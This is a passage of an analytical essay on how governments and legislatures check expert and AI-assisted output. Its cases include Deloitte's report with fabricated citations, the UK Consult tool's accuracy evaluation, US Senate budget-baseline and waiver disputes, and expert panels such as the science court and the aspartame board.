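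The contract made the last instalment conditional on a report that met professional standards, so on 8 September the department demanded A$97,587 back. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte paid. According to Region (2025), the corrected report went online on 3 October, 42 days after the journalist's first query and 50 days after the original appeared. Deloitte's chief executive apologised on 14 October in a letter that reached the Senate.

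Deloitte owed these duties to its client, so Rudge and the journalist had no right to a correction. If the department had been content with the report, the two could only have kept publishing.

### Errors without a victim

KPMG had a strong reason to complain about a false accusation, and Crawford could say with authority that she hadn't written a book, but other inventions harm nobody in particular. ANU's *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* describes evidence that Rainforest Reserves Australia, a campaign group opposed to renewable energy, gave to a Senate inquiry into climate misinformation. The evidence referred to wind farms and academic articles that don't exist. When the press confronted the group, it sent a 1,500-word response, and later acknowledged that AI had helped to write that too.

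In April 2026, South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft national policy on AI because at least six of its 67 academic references were fictitious. Maruccia (2026), in *A government used AI to write its AI regulations*, expects most of the provisions to return in the next draft. Withdrawing the whole draft was reasonable because the government was still consulting the public, and people can't judge a proposal properly if some of its evidence is made up.

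| Document | Who found the error | Evidence | Result | Duty to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submission on consulting firms, 2023 | The accused firms | The firms' knowledge of their own work | False sections removed | None that the firms could enforce in court |
| Deloitte's report, 2025 | An academic and a journalist | A scholar's denial; the court order | Corrected 42 days after the first query | Deloitte's contract with the department |
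| Submission to the climate inquiry | The press | Wind farms and articles that don't exist | Public exposure | None apparent |
| South African draft policy, 2026 | Officials, by Maruccia's account | At least six articles that don't exist | Draft withdrawn | None apparent; the minister decided |

Fake references probably dominate the known cases because they are easy to prove. Anyone with a library catalogue can show that a book doesn't exist, but it is harder to show that a report misuses a real one. The journalist also complained that Deloitte had cited the welfare scholar Terry Carney in support of a recommendation although his article argued the other way. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and the objection misguided. To settle it, someone who knew the field would have had to read both texts, and no one was responsible for doing so.

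### Fifty thousand responses in two hours

AI can also introduce errors when officials use it to sort the views people have submitted. The UK government's tool for this is called Consult. The government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. An independent commission ran the review, but the task was much like a parliamentary committee's task of sorting the tenants' letters on a housing bill.

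The Independent Water Commission (2025) counted 50,114 responses, about 96 percent of which came through campaigns by groups such as 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage. It separately considered 4,146 responses from two campaigns that didn't follow its questionnaire. Policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities one by one, so a person read any unusual points they contained. Members of the public who filled in the questionnaire probably depended on the software to pick up any unusual points they made.

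Consult works in two stages. It first groups the answers to each question into draft themes, which officials edit. A language model then assigns one or more of the approved themes to every answer. To measure how well this second stage works, evaluators compare the tool's themes with a reviewer's. Precision, $P$, is the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepts, and recall, $R$, is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found. The F1 score combines them:

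$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the reviewer finds themes A and C in an answer and the tool finds only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. The evaluators average this over all the answers.

In the water review, Consult had F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of reviewers, who scored 0.74 against each other. The government announced that Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 percent of the time. This comparison is unfair because Consult had two chances to agree and each group had one. A tool that copied the first group's answers would have scored 100 percent. The F1 scores are a better guide, and they suggest a modest lead for Consult.

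*Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, is a fuller evaluation. It covers a consultation on disability benefits and involved 125 reviewers and 87,738 answers. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged in 73 percent of the answers, and its average F1 score was 0.816. Two reviewers gave identical themes in 65 percent of cases, with an F1 score of 0.710 against each other. The team also found that Consult did about equally well for people with and without disabilities. For an earlier Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, French, Ryall and colleagues (2026) found a lower F1 score of 0.76 in *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*.

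There is reason to doubt that Consult sorts submissions better than a person does. Reviewers in the disability evaluation saw the tool's themes before choosing their own, and accepting a ticked box takes less effort than changing it. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* addressed this problem by testing the department's tool with reviewers who could see the software's answers and with reviewers who couldn't.

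The other reason is that 0.816 and 0.710 come from different phases of the evaluation, and experts gave feedback on the list of themes in between. Scores for campaign responses differed widely between the phases. In the first, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the second, it scored about 0.86. The Incubator says that performance "improved markedly", but a change in the themes or in how people reviewed them seems a more likely explanation than the tool becoming that much better at the same job. This matters for the water review because most of its responses came from campaigns.

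Consult is probably about as consistent as a person on ordinary answers. That would be a good result for £240, but consistency tests can't show whether the tool interpreted a particular respondent's answer correctly.

### Could a respondent find out?

Respondents to the water review could learn from the Commission's published summary that it had used AI. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, calls for this kind of disclosure in an interview for *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). But the summary doesn't show which themes the tool assigned to each answer. For one question, 361 people wrote in their own priority for the water system, and the Commission listed the top five themes, the fifth of which appeared in 9 percent of the answers. Someone whose point isn't among the five can't tell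 whether few others raised it or the tool missed it.

Publishing every response with its themes would let people check the sorting. The Independent Water Commission told respondents in its *Call for Evidence* (2025) that it might publish their responses without their names. When an MP asked the government to release the submissions, Hardy (2025) replied for the environment department in *Independent Water Commission* that the decision was the Commission's.

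Respondents' other options are poor. Someone who gave her name could request her personal data, which might include the themes assigned to her answer if officials had kept them linked to her. Consult's code is public, so a respondent who can program could run it on her answer, but the result might differ from the original one. Human checkers are unlikely to have caught the mistake. In the disability evaluation, they took a median of 19 seconds per answer. At that speed, 22 hours is enough to check about 4,200 answers, which would cover fewer than 4,200 people because many answered several questions.

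A simpler option would be to send each respondent a receipt listing the themes the tool assigned to their answers, with a way to object. *Traceable by Design*, by Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, describes a system for EU consultations that ties every topic it extracts to a verbatim quote. From a receipt with such quotes, a tenant could see that the software had recorded her remark about rent but not the one about mould. The themes are ready within hours, so she could object before officials wrote their report. Campaign groups might have to forward the receipts to their supporters, whose addresses officials may not have.

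### What a random check can miss

Officials can estimate the total number of errors without asking anyone. Suppose, with invented figures, that they draw 400 of 50,000 responses at random, read them carefully and find that the tool misfiled 20. The estimated error rate is $\hat{p}=20/400=5$ percent. The usual approximation for a 95 percent confidence interval is

$$\hat{p}\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}=0.05\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times0.95}{400}}\approx0.05\pm0.021$$

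or about 2.9 to 7.1 percent. Across all 50,000 responses, that means roughly 1,400 to 3,600 misfiled ones. The check is cheap and a committee could publish the result. But it identifies only the 20 people in the sample, so the others still don't know that the tool misread them.

The error count also depends on who does the checking. Two reviewers in the disability evaluation gave different themes to 35 percent of answers, which would be 140 answers in a sample of 400. Before checking begins, officials have to decide whether a missing secondary theme is an error or only a difference of opinion.

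A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in one group of responses. Suppose that 1,000 of the 50,000 responses are in Welsh and the tool misfiles half of them. Those 500 errors add only one percentage point to the overall error rate, and a random 400 would include about eight Welsh responses, too few to show much about how the tool handles Welsh. Officials who suspect such a problem should sample that group separately.

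Rare arguments are even easier to miss. Suppose that 50 people point out that a clause in a housing bill would accidentally remove protection from tenants in converted offices, and the tool files all 50 under "general comments". The chance that a random sample of 400 contains none of them is about

$$\left(1-\frac{400}{50{,}000}\right)^{50}\approx0.67$$

so two times out of three the checkers would never see the argument. They would need a sample of about 2,900 for a 95 percent chance of seeing it even once. If only one person had spotted the problem, a sample of 400 would have a 0.8 percent chance of including her.

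How much this matters depends on the purpose of the consultation. The Incubator argues that policymakers usually care more about which themes are most common than about exact counts, and its check of the rankings leaves out themes that appear in fewer than 5 percent of answers. That is reasonable if a consultation works like an opinion poll. But people choose whether to respond, and when campaigns supply 96 percent of the responses, the most common themes may mainly show which campaign was best organised. A legislature can learn more from one person who has found a mistake in the bill, even if nobody else noticed it.

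To find such arguments, someone has to read the answers that don't fit the list of themes. Reviewers in the disability evaluation marked 4.5 percent of answers "none of the above", which the Incubator for AI took as a sign that the list was complete enough. Consult didn't have that option, so it couldn't flag an argument that nobody had anticipated. According to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the Incubator plans a wider release in 2027, which leaves time to add the option. At the 4.5 percent rate, people would need to read about 2,250 of 50,000 answers, which would take about twelve hours at the reviewers' median speed.

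## The US Congress: budget estimates and the Senate parliamentarian

Legislators were arguing over the output of computer models long before any of them used AI to sort letters. In 1974 the US Congress set up the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that estimates what bills would cost, so that members would not have to depend on the president's figures. A CBO estimate can determine whether a bill needs 51 or 60 votes in the Senate. But CBO can't make Congress use its figures, and in 2025 the Senate's Republican majority measured the costliest part of its tax bill from a different starting point, which lowered the estimated cost.

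### How CBO reaches a figure

CBO begins with a baseline, a ten-year projection of federal spending, revenue and deficits that generally assumes current laws don't change. Its analysts then project the budget again as if the bill had passed. They estimate, for example, how many people would claim a new benefit, and whether a tax would lead companies to invest less. The bill's estimated cost is the difference between the two projections. The figures for taxes come from the Joint Committee on Taxation (Congressional Budget Office, 2025), a congressional committee with its own economists.

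Standard estimates treat the size of the economy as fixed, but for some large bills CBO also publishes an estimate that includes the bill's effects on the economy. It first put the cost of the House's 2025 tax bill at $2.4 trillion over ten years. Fortune (2025) reported that the figure rose to $2.8 trillion once CBO included economic effects. It rose mainly because CBO expected the bill to raise interest rates, which would add $441 billion to the payments on debt already in the baseline.

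CBO publishes descriptions of its main models, the code for some of them, and reports on the accuracy of its past projections. Outsiders still can't rerun most estimates, because some of the models use confidential tax records and the analysts rely on judgement. In 2017 Senator Mike Lee introduced the CBO Show Your Work Act, which would have required the agency to publish the models and data behind its estimates, but Congress didn't pass it. Members can ask CBO to repeat an estimate with different assumptions, which is close to the "what-if" access that Freiesleben and colleagues propose for loan applicants.

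Critics cannot formally appeal an estimate, so they publish arguments or rival figures. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, complained in June 2025 that CBO had underestimated revenue after the 2017 tax cuts by $1.5 trillion. Even if he was right about the gap, it doesn't show that the tax cuts produced the extra money, because high inflation after 2021 also raised tax receipts.

Outside economists can sometimes recalculate an official estimate themselves. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt* took an estimate in which the Senate's tax bill appeared to save money and reworked it on CBO's usual baseline. The committee, which campaigns for lower deficits, counted about $4.45 trillion of tax cuts and nearly $0.3 trillion of new spending, less almost $1.5 trillion of spending cuts, for a net cost of roughly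 $3.25 trillion before interest. CBO's figure on the same baseline was nearly $3.3 trillion.

### From an estimate to a ruling

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills, limits debate so that a simple majority can pass them. The Byrd rule, section 313 of the Congressional Budget Act, restricts what these bills may contain. Two of its tests depend on estimates. A committee that fails to meet its instructions in the budget resolution risks losing the provisions that cost money, and its part of the bill may not add to deficits after the years the resolution covers. In 2025 the Senate Finance Committee could add up to $1.5 trillion to deficits over ten years.

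Section 312 of the *Congressional Budget Act of 1974* (Budget Counsel) requires the Senate to determine budget amounts "on the basis of estimates made by the Committee on the Budget". The committee normally uses estimates from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), but the section doesn't mention CBO.

The Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Points of Order in the Senate* (2025) explains that the presiding officer generally doesn't enforce the Senate's rules unless a senator raises a point of order. The presiding officer then rules on it, with advice from the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who specialises in the Senate's rules and precedents. Elizabeth MacDonough has held the post since 2012. Her advice is not binding, but presiding officers nearly always follow it.

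Much of the argument over a reconciliation bill takes place before the debate, when the two parties put their cases to the parliamentarian in private and the majority rewrites provisions that she thinks would break the Byrd rule. According to Fortune's *After a dramatic vote, the Senate pushes ahead on Trump’s tax break and spending cut plan* (2025), Republicans revised parts of the 2025 bill in this way, including a plan to shift food stamp costs to the states.

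Senators who dislike the result have several options, and the votes they need depend on the rule involved:

| Aim | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Waive the Byrd rule for a provision | 60 |
| Overturn a ruling on the Byrd rule | 60 |
| Overturn a ruling on most other Senate rules | A simple majority |
| Settle a question that the presiding officer refers to the Senate under rule XX | Usually a simple majority |

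The 60-vote requirement can defeat a motion that most senators support, as it did in June 2026 with a motion to waive the Budget Act for an amendment about the White House ballroom. The count was 52 to 47 in Senate Periodical Press Gallery's *Thursday, June 4, 2026* (2026) and 53 to 46 in Senate Democrats' *Wrap Up for Thursday, June 4, 2026* (2026).

The 60-vote requirement helps whoever wins the presiding officer's ruling. Senators need 60 votes to save a provision that he finds in breach of the Byrd rule, and also to remove one that he finds compliant. A minority party doesn't have 60 votes, so the majority has a strong reason to obtain a favourable ruling. The majority supplies the presiding officer and also has some power over the parliamentarian. In 2001 the Republican leadership dismissed the parliamentarian, Robert Dove, after he had given unwelcome advice on budget bills.

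### Two baselines for one bill

The 2025 reconciliation bill, which Republicans called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, made permanent many 2017 tax cuts that were due to expire at the end of 2025. CBO normally uses a *current-law* baseline, which assumed that the cuts would expire, so extending them was counted as a cost. A *current-policy* baseline assumes that existing tax cuts continue, so extending them is counted as costing nothing.

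The budget resolution for the bill let the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, Lindsey Graham, adjust the baseline. He adjusted it to assume that 26 provisions of the 2017 law would continue. CBO then published one estimate using his baseline and another using its own. *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance*, by CBO director Swagel (2025), gives the results for the part of the bill containing the tax cuts. Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) gives the figures for the whole bill.

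| Effect on deficits, 2025–2034 | Current law | Current policy for the tax cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Finance title | Nearly $3.5 trillion more | $0.3 trillion less |
| Whole Senate bill | Nearly $3.3 trillion more | $0.5 trillion less |

The two estimates look contradictory but rest on the same view of the bill. Each subtracts the deficit in a baseline from the deficit that CBO expects if the bill passes:

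$$\text{cost}_{\text{law}}=\text{deficit}_{\text{bill}}-\text{deficit}_{\text{law}}$$

$$\text{cost}_{\text{policy}}=\text{deficit}_{\text{bill}}-\text{deficit}_{\text{policy}}$$

If we subtract the second line from the first, the bill drops out:

$$\text{cost}_{\text{law}}-\text{cost}_{\text{policy}}=\text{deficit}_{\text{policy}}-\text{deficit}_{\text{law}}$$

The gap should therefore be about the same in both rows of the table, and it is. For the finance title it is 3.5 + 0.3 = 3.8 trillion dollars, and for the whole bill it is 3.3 + 0.5 = 3.8 trillion dollars. This is the cost of keeping the 26 provisions. The choice of baseline moved that amount from the bill's cost to the starting point, without changing how much the government would have to borrow.

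The finance title passed both tests under Graham's baseline. Under a current-law baseline it would have failed both, because it exceeded its $1.5 trillion limit by about $2 trillion and added to deficits after 2034.

Democrats wanted to argue the question before the parliamentarian. Republicans "flat-out refused" to attend such a meeting, according to an unnamed source in The Hill's *Democrats fail to overturn ruling that tax cuts in GOP megabill don’t add to deficit*. A spokesperson for the Budget Committee told Deseret News (2025) that the meeting was unnecessary because section 312 gave the decision to Graham.

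On 29 June Thune raised a point of order against an amendment he had offered on Graham's behalf, which contained the whole bill. He said he expected the objection to fail. The presiding officer, also a Republican, cited section 312 and ruled that he had to rely on the Budget Committee's figures. The ruling favoured the majority, and the Democrats would now need 60 votes to reverse it.

Democrats appealed anyway, but first made parliamentary inquiries (formal questions to the presiding officer about procedure). According to the Congressional Record (2025), Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, asked whether the Senate had ever enforced the budget rules on a reconciliation bill with anything except a current-law baseline, and the presiding officer said no. He also confirmed that the finance title used current policy for taxes and current law for health programmes such as Medicaid, and that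 CBO had scored the other nine titles on current law.

The Senate upheld the ruling the next day by 53 votes to 47. Thune then raised a second point of order, about the $1.5 trillion limit, with the same result. According to the Congressional Record (2025), every Republican voted to uphold both rulings, including Susan Collins, Rand Paul and Thom Tillis, who opposed the bill itself. On 1 July the Senate adopted the amendment by 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

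Graham denied that anyone had overruled MacDonough, saying she had told them the baseline was up to him. That may be true, but she published no advice that would let people check it.

### The vote on California's car rules

A month earlier, the Senate had set aside a different kind of expert view. The Clean Air Act generally stops states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can exempt California by granting a waiver. Other states may then copy California's standards. Republicans wanted to revoke three waivers, including one for rules that would end most sales of new petrol cars by 2035. They hoped to use the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets Congress cancel recent agency rules by simple majority.

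The difficulty was whether a waiver is a "rule". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress and also gives legal opinions, had decided in 2023 that an earlier California waiver wasn't one. The Republican senator Shelley Moore Capito had requested that decision. The EPA had taken the same view in its notices about the three waivers, but in February 2025, under the new administration, it sent the waivers to Congress as rules.

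*Observations Regarding the Environmental Protection Agency's Submission of Notices of Decision* (2025) applies GAO's earlier reasoning to the three waivers. A rule sets general principles for the future, while an order decides a particular case on its facts. Each waiver was an order because the EPA, after a hearing, had given one state permission to enforce specific regulations. GAO added that even if the waivers were rules, the Review Act excludes rules addressed to a particular party. GAO had twice asked the EPA why it had changed its position and received no explanation.

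GAO called the document its views rather than a decision, because it doesn't normally issue decisions on actions that an agency has already submitted as rules. A piece in the Yale Journal on Regulation stressed that the document didn't bind Congress or the parliamentarian. Legal Planet (2025) reported in April that MacDonough had nevertheless reached the same conclusion. Republicans replied that she hadn't made a formal ruling, according to NOTUS's *Senate Overturns California’s Electric Vehicle Mandate in Defiance of Parliamentarian*.

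On 21 May Thune avoided a direct vote on the parliamentarian's advice. He brought up a resolution about safety standards for hydrogen vehicles and used it to raise two points of order about the Review Act in general. The first was that senators could raise points of order under the Act, which the Democrats said its text ruled out. The second was that a resolution should get the fast procedure if it met the Act's requirements or if GAO had decided that the agency's action was a rule.

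The presiding officer said the Senate hadn't considered either question before, so under rule XX she made no ruling and put both to a vote. Each passed by 51 to 46 (Congressional Record, 2025). Under this wording, a favourable GAO decision can make the fast procedure available, but the Senate may still be able to use it after an unfavourable one.

Schumer tried to delay the votes with motions to recess for 90, 60, 30, 15 and 10 minutes, and then to adjourn, but all of them failed. The next day the Senate cancelled the waivers by 51 to 44, 51 to 43 and 49 to 46, as Senate Periodical Press Gallery's *Thursday, May 22, 2025* (2025) records. All three majorities were too small to end debate on an ordinary bill.

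### Who should choose the measure

There is a good case that senators were entitled to choose the baseline. A baseline is a decision about what to compare a bill with, so it isn't true or false in the way that a figure for Aisha's income is. Both comparisons are informative. A family whose taxes stay the same won't feel that it has received a tax cut, but the government will have to borrow more than it would have under existing law. The usual baseline is also inconsistent, because the law requires CBO to assume that some large spending programmes, such as food stamps, continue after they expire.

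Section 312 names the Budget Committee, and both chambers had approved the resolution that let Graham adjust the baseline. CBO's staff aren't accountable to voters, and knowing more about budgets doesn't by itself entitle them to decide.

These arguments are convincing about whether to pass the tax cuts, but much less so about whether the bill complied with the Byrd rule, which exists to limit what a bare majority can do. A limit of $1.5 trillion doesn't restrain a majority that can redefine what counts towards it. The 2017 law kept its estimated cost down by making many of its tax cuts expire after 2025. In 2025 Graham's baseline treated extending them as free, so neither bill had to count their cost after 2025 under the budget rules.

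Another party could do the same with spending. Suppose Congress passes a programme that costs $100 billion a year, but only for one year at first. The official cost is $100 billion. If Congress then extends the programme for nine years using a current-policy baseline, the official cost of the extension is zero, although the government will spend another $900 billion.

Graham's baseline was also selective. It assumed that tax cuts from 2017 would continue, but not the larger health insurance tax credits that Democrats had passed in 2021 and extended in 2022. Both were due to expire at the end of 2025. Someone who sincerely thought current policy was the better comparison would presumably have included both.

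As precedents, Thune cited a 2012 deal in which the Obama administration had used the phrase "current policy baseline" for extending earlier tax cuts, and Graham cited a 2008 farm bill and 2022 funding for Head Start, a preschool programme. Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee, replied that the Head Start change never appeared in a reconciliation bill and that the official estimate in 2012 had used current law. These examples show that budget chairmen have some freedom over baselines, but not that they had used it to get a bill past the Byrd rule.

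The override on California is harder to defend, because the question was what an existing law meant. GAO and the parliamentarian had both answered it, GAO in 2023, before the dispute over these three waivers began. Axios' *Senate nixes California car-emission rules after procedural spat* (2025) reports that Republicans argued they were asserting the Senate's prerogative against GAO. They have a point, since the constitution lets each chamber set its own rules and GAO isn't a court, but that authority doesn't show that the Senate interpreted the law correctly.

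In the debate, the Democratic senator Sheldon Whitehouse listed three other ways Republicans could have reached their goal. Each would have required the majority to persuade someone outside its party. The EPA could have withdrawn the waivers through its own procedure, as it did in 2019 with an earlier waiver, but it would then have had to defend its reasons in court. The government could have negotiated with California. Or Congress could have amended the Review Act, which would have needed 60 votes in the Senate to end debate.

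On balance, the check on the majority failed in both cases, but independent information was still available, so senators who voted for the tax bill could not plausibly claim they hadn't known about the $3.5 trillion.

### How the public could tell

This was possible mainly because CBO had published a second estimate that the majority didn't want to use. Merkley had asked CBO to apply the two tests to its own baseline, and he put the reply into the official record minutes before the second vote. If the Budget Committee had produced the only estimate, the public would have seen a bill that appeared to save half a trillion dollars. A committee that relies on a single AI summary of its evidence likewise has no second summary from an independent body to compare it with.

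The appeals also helped, even though the Democrats had almost no chance of winning them, because each one forced all 100 senators to vote by name on a dispute that the majority might have preferred to settle in a committee office. The parliamentary inquiries put on record that the baseline was new. In the California case, GAO had published its reasoning eleven weeks before the vote, so anyone could compare it with what the Senate did.

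The parliamentarian's part was much less visible because she usually gives her advice in private. The public learns of it from the parties, who can disagree about whether she has ruled at all. Written reasons would have made Graham's claim about her advice easy to check.

In the short term, the overrides did the majority little harm. The Republicans lost one long night in each dispute. Clerks read the whole tax bill aloud, and the session on 21 May ended at 1:21 in the morning after fourteen recorded votes, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025). The longer-term drawback is that later majorities can use the same methods. Schumer warned the Republicans that they wouldn't like this once they were in the minority.

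The Review Act precedent has already encouraged more submissions to Congress. E&E News' *EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw* reports that the EPA has since sent another batch of waivers, including one from 2009. Whitehouse had predicted that an administration could submit leases, permits and almost any other past decision in this way. California and other states sued over the first three waivers, but their case is difficult because the Review Act bars courts from reviewing determinations made under it.

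The baseline ruling has done less damage so far, and it does not leave every budget objection to Graham. The day after the votes, the presiding officer upheld Schumer's objection to three lines of the bill, as Senate Daily Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025) notes. Those lines contained the name "One Big Beautiful Bill Act", which has no cost for a chairman to estimate. The Hill's *Graham claims sole authority to decide if GOP megabill complies with budget laws* therefore interprets the ruling too broadly in treating every budget objection as his to decide.

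The parliamentarian also kept some influence over spending. In 2026 she advised that funds for the White House ballroom broke the Byrd rule. Ballotpedia's *Senate moves reconciliation 2.0 to the floor for debate after stalled negotiations* (2026) lists this as one of two reasons the next reconciliation bill missed the president's deadline.

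## Expert panels on disputed technical facts, from the science court to AI review

In the fight over the 2025 tax bill, both sides could accept CBO's arithmetic and still argue about the baseline. In other disputes, experts disagree about the facts themselves, such as whether a sweetener causes tumours or how often an AI tool misreads tenants' letters. An expert panel is a group of specialists appointed to judge such technical questions, leaving policy choices to the people responsible for them. The most famous plan for such panels dates from 1967, and no government has carried it out in full.

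### The science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, proposed an "institution for scientific judgment" in the journal *Science*. He wanted to separate the scientific part of a public decision from its moral and political parts, keep the scientists who judge apart from those who argue, and publish the findings. In 1976 a presidential task force turned his proposal into a procedure, which became known as the science court:

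1. Each side of a controversy has a case manager, who argues for it with the help of scientists.
2. The case managers write down the factual claims they rely on. Each accepts or challenges the other's claims, and the accepted ones need no hearing.
3. They argue about the remaining claims in public, under a neutral referee, and cross-examine each other.
4. A panel of scientists acting as judges publishes its findings on each claim. The judges may find that the evidence is inconclusive and say whether more research would help.

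The judges would come from neighbouring disciplines. In a dispute about a chemical and brain tumours, for example, one judge might be a pathologist who studies another organ. She could follow the argument but would have no published position to defend.

Kantrowitz (1977), in *Science Court Experiment*, limits the science court to determining what scientists know when a controversial decision depends on that knowledge. The court would not recommend a policy. In the version described in *Proposed Science Court*, a finding holds only until new evidence appears, so a later study could reopen a question without proof that the judges had made a mistake.

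Critics objected that facts and values don't separate so cleanly. Somebody has to choose the question, and that choice can favour one side. In 1977 Minnesota's governor, Rudy Perpich, proposed a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line. Farmers who opposed the line wanted the hearing to cover whether the state needed it at all, as well as its effects on health. The two sides never agreed on terms, and the hearing didn't take place.

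Values also affect how much evidence is enough. Suppose the studies make it 80 percent likely that a chemical is harmless. Whether a judge should call it safe depends on how bad it would be to ban a harmless chemical compared with selling a dangerous one, and biology can't settle that. Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, describes the court's subject as disagreements over the facts and their proper interpretation. Values are much harder to keep out of the interpretation than out of the facts.

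The usual reply is that even a rough separation is useful. "This sweetener is safe" combines a claim about how many rats developed tumours, which scientists can judge, with one about how much risk people should accept, which they can leave to others. Advisers who work in private combine the two anyway, and nobody cross-examines them. A legislature can also decide in advance how much evidence it requires, so the judges only have to apply that standard. That is a good answer, but scientists may still disagree about whether the evidence meets the standard, as they did over aspartame.

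### The aspartame board

The nearest thing to a test of the science court was a Public Board of Inquiry at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency had approved aspartame, an artificial sweetener made by G. D. Searle, in July 1974. John Olney, a psychiatrist who had studied how certain amino acids affect animals' brains, and James Turner, a consumer lawyer, objected that it might cause brain damage in children. They gave up their legal right to a formal hearing on condition that three scientists from outside the agency hear the case, a procedure the FDA had never used before, according to its *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981).

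Olney, Searle and the FDA's Bureau of Foods, which supported approval, all nominated candidates. The acting commissioner chose Walle Nauta, a brain scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Vernon Young, a nutritional biochemist there; and Peter Lampert, a pathologist at the University of California, San Diego.

The parties had agreed to the board in November 1975, but the FDA postponed it because a task force had found some of Searle's studies questionable. Auditors spent more than two years checking 15 important studies and concluded that the data were authentic. The board heard three days of evidence in early 1980 and ruled that October.

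The board agreed with Searle about brain damage. An adult weighing 60 kilograms would have to drink about 24 litres of sweetened drinks in one sitting to reach the blood level that the board considered risky in pregnancy. But it agreed with Olney about brain tumours, a question he had added later. The rat studies didn't rule out that aspartame caused tumours, and the board thought they suggested it might, so it withdrew the approval until Searle had done more animal tests.

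Under the FDA's rules, this was an initial decision that the commissioner could reverse. In July 1981 a new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, upheld the finding on brain damage, reversed the one on tumours, and approved the sweetener.

Much of the disagreement concerned how often this strain of rat develops brain tumours without aspartame. The board gave considerable weight to published studies with rates of 0.09, 0.6 and 0.7 percent. In Searle's studies, 7 of the 356 untreated rats (about 2 percent) had developed tumours, and the board thought this rate too far from the published ones for Searle's studies to count as adequate evidence of safety. Hayes replied with National Cancer Institute data on untreated rats of the same strain and from the same supplier, of which 8 of 368 (2.2 percent) had tumours. He also argued that pathologists are more likely to miss a tumour than to report one that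 isn't there, which makes the low rates more doubtful than the high ones.

If the true background rate was 0.7 percent, Searle's untreated rats should have had about $356\times0.007\approx2.5$ tumours, and the chance of seven or more was about 1.4 percent. Aspartame can't have caused the excess, because these rats ate none. Either the published rates were too low for these rats, as Hayes believed, or something was wrong with Searle's studies, which is closer to the board's view. The cancer institute's figures support Hayes's explanation.

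He then compared Searle's treated rats with its untreated ones. Everyone agreed that this comparison showed no effect in one of the two main studies. In the other, the board had seen signs that tumours increased with the dose and appeared earlier. Hayes answered that the dose pattern depended largely on a single unusual tumour and that the claim about timing rested partly on factual errors. He also cited a new Japanese study, which Searle's opponents had not had the chance to criticise at the hearing.

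His conclusion is more questionable than his statistics. The law required Searle to prove safety, which the FDA's regulations define as "a reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" that the additive isn't harmful. The FDA had chosen three competent scientists, and all three had doubts. UPI (1987) later reported that three of the six members of Hayes's review team were unconvinced too. One of them, the statistician Satya Dubey, had called the tumour data "worrisome". Hayes may well have been right about the rats, but he could easily have defended asking for another study.

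Hayes also headed the agency whose Bureau of Foods had argued for approval and lost. In 1987, GAO found no evidence that anyone had pressed him to approve aspartame. But an official who reviews a panel's ruling against his own agency will attract suspicion even if he is honest.

The procedure forced Commissioner Hayes to explain himself. He answered the board's findings in detail and reprinted parts of its decision, so readers can see where he and the board differed. He also caught a mistake in a section he accepted. The board had compared aspartame with a quarter-pound hamburger, which it thought contained 4,000 milligrams of the amino acid phenylalanine, a figure from one of Searle's witnesses. The correct figure for a cooked hamburger is about 1,150. The error didn't change the result, but three distinguished scientists had repeated one side's number without checking it.

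### The breast implant panel

In the 1990s, thousands of women sued the makers of silicone breast implants, claiming that the implants had caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. Sam Pointer, the American federal judge coordinating the lawsuits, appointed a different kind of panel in 1996, under a rule that lets courts call their own experts. Its members were an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist. A separate group of advisers had searched for neutral candidates.

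Both sides could submit studies and question the panel's members under oath. In late 1998 the panel reported that the evidence didn't support a link between implants and these diseases. Lawyers for the women had asked Pointer to disqualify the rheumatologist, who had financial dealings with one of the manufacturers while serving on the panel. Pointer refused, but a rule set in advance for such cases would have avoided the dispute.

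This panel had less formal power than the aspartame board. The board could revoke an approval, subject to the commissioner's review, while the court's scientists could only give evidence, which a jury was free to reject. Yet the panel probably had more lasting influence, because it answered a general question that arose in thousands of lawsuits, and courts around the country could use its members' recorded testimony. It left out questions about individual women, such as whether an implant had ruptured and whether the maker had warned of the risk. This was a practical way to separate a technical dispute from a legal one, and it gave an advisory opinion almost the effect of a general ruling.

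### Peer review in Canada

Governments have begun to use expert reviewers for AI too, though often before anyone has complained. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied since April 2019 to federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions. Before using a system, a department completes the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The score gives the system an impact level, which determines how much review it needs. As of early 2025, the levels were:

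| Level | Likely effect on people | Peer review |
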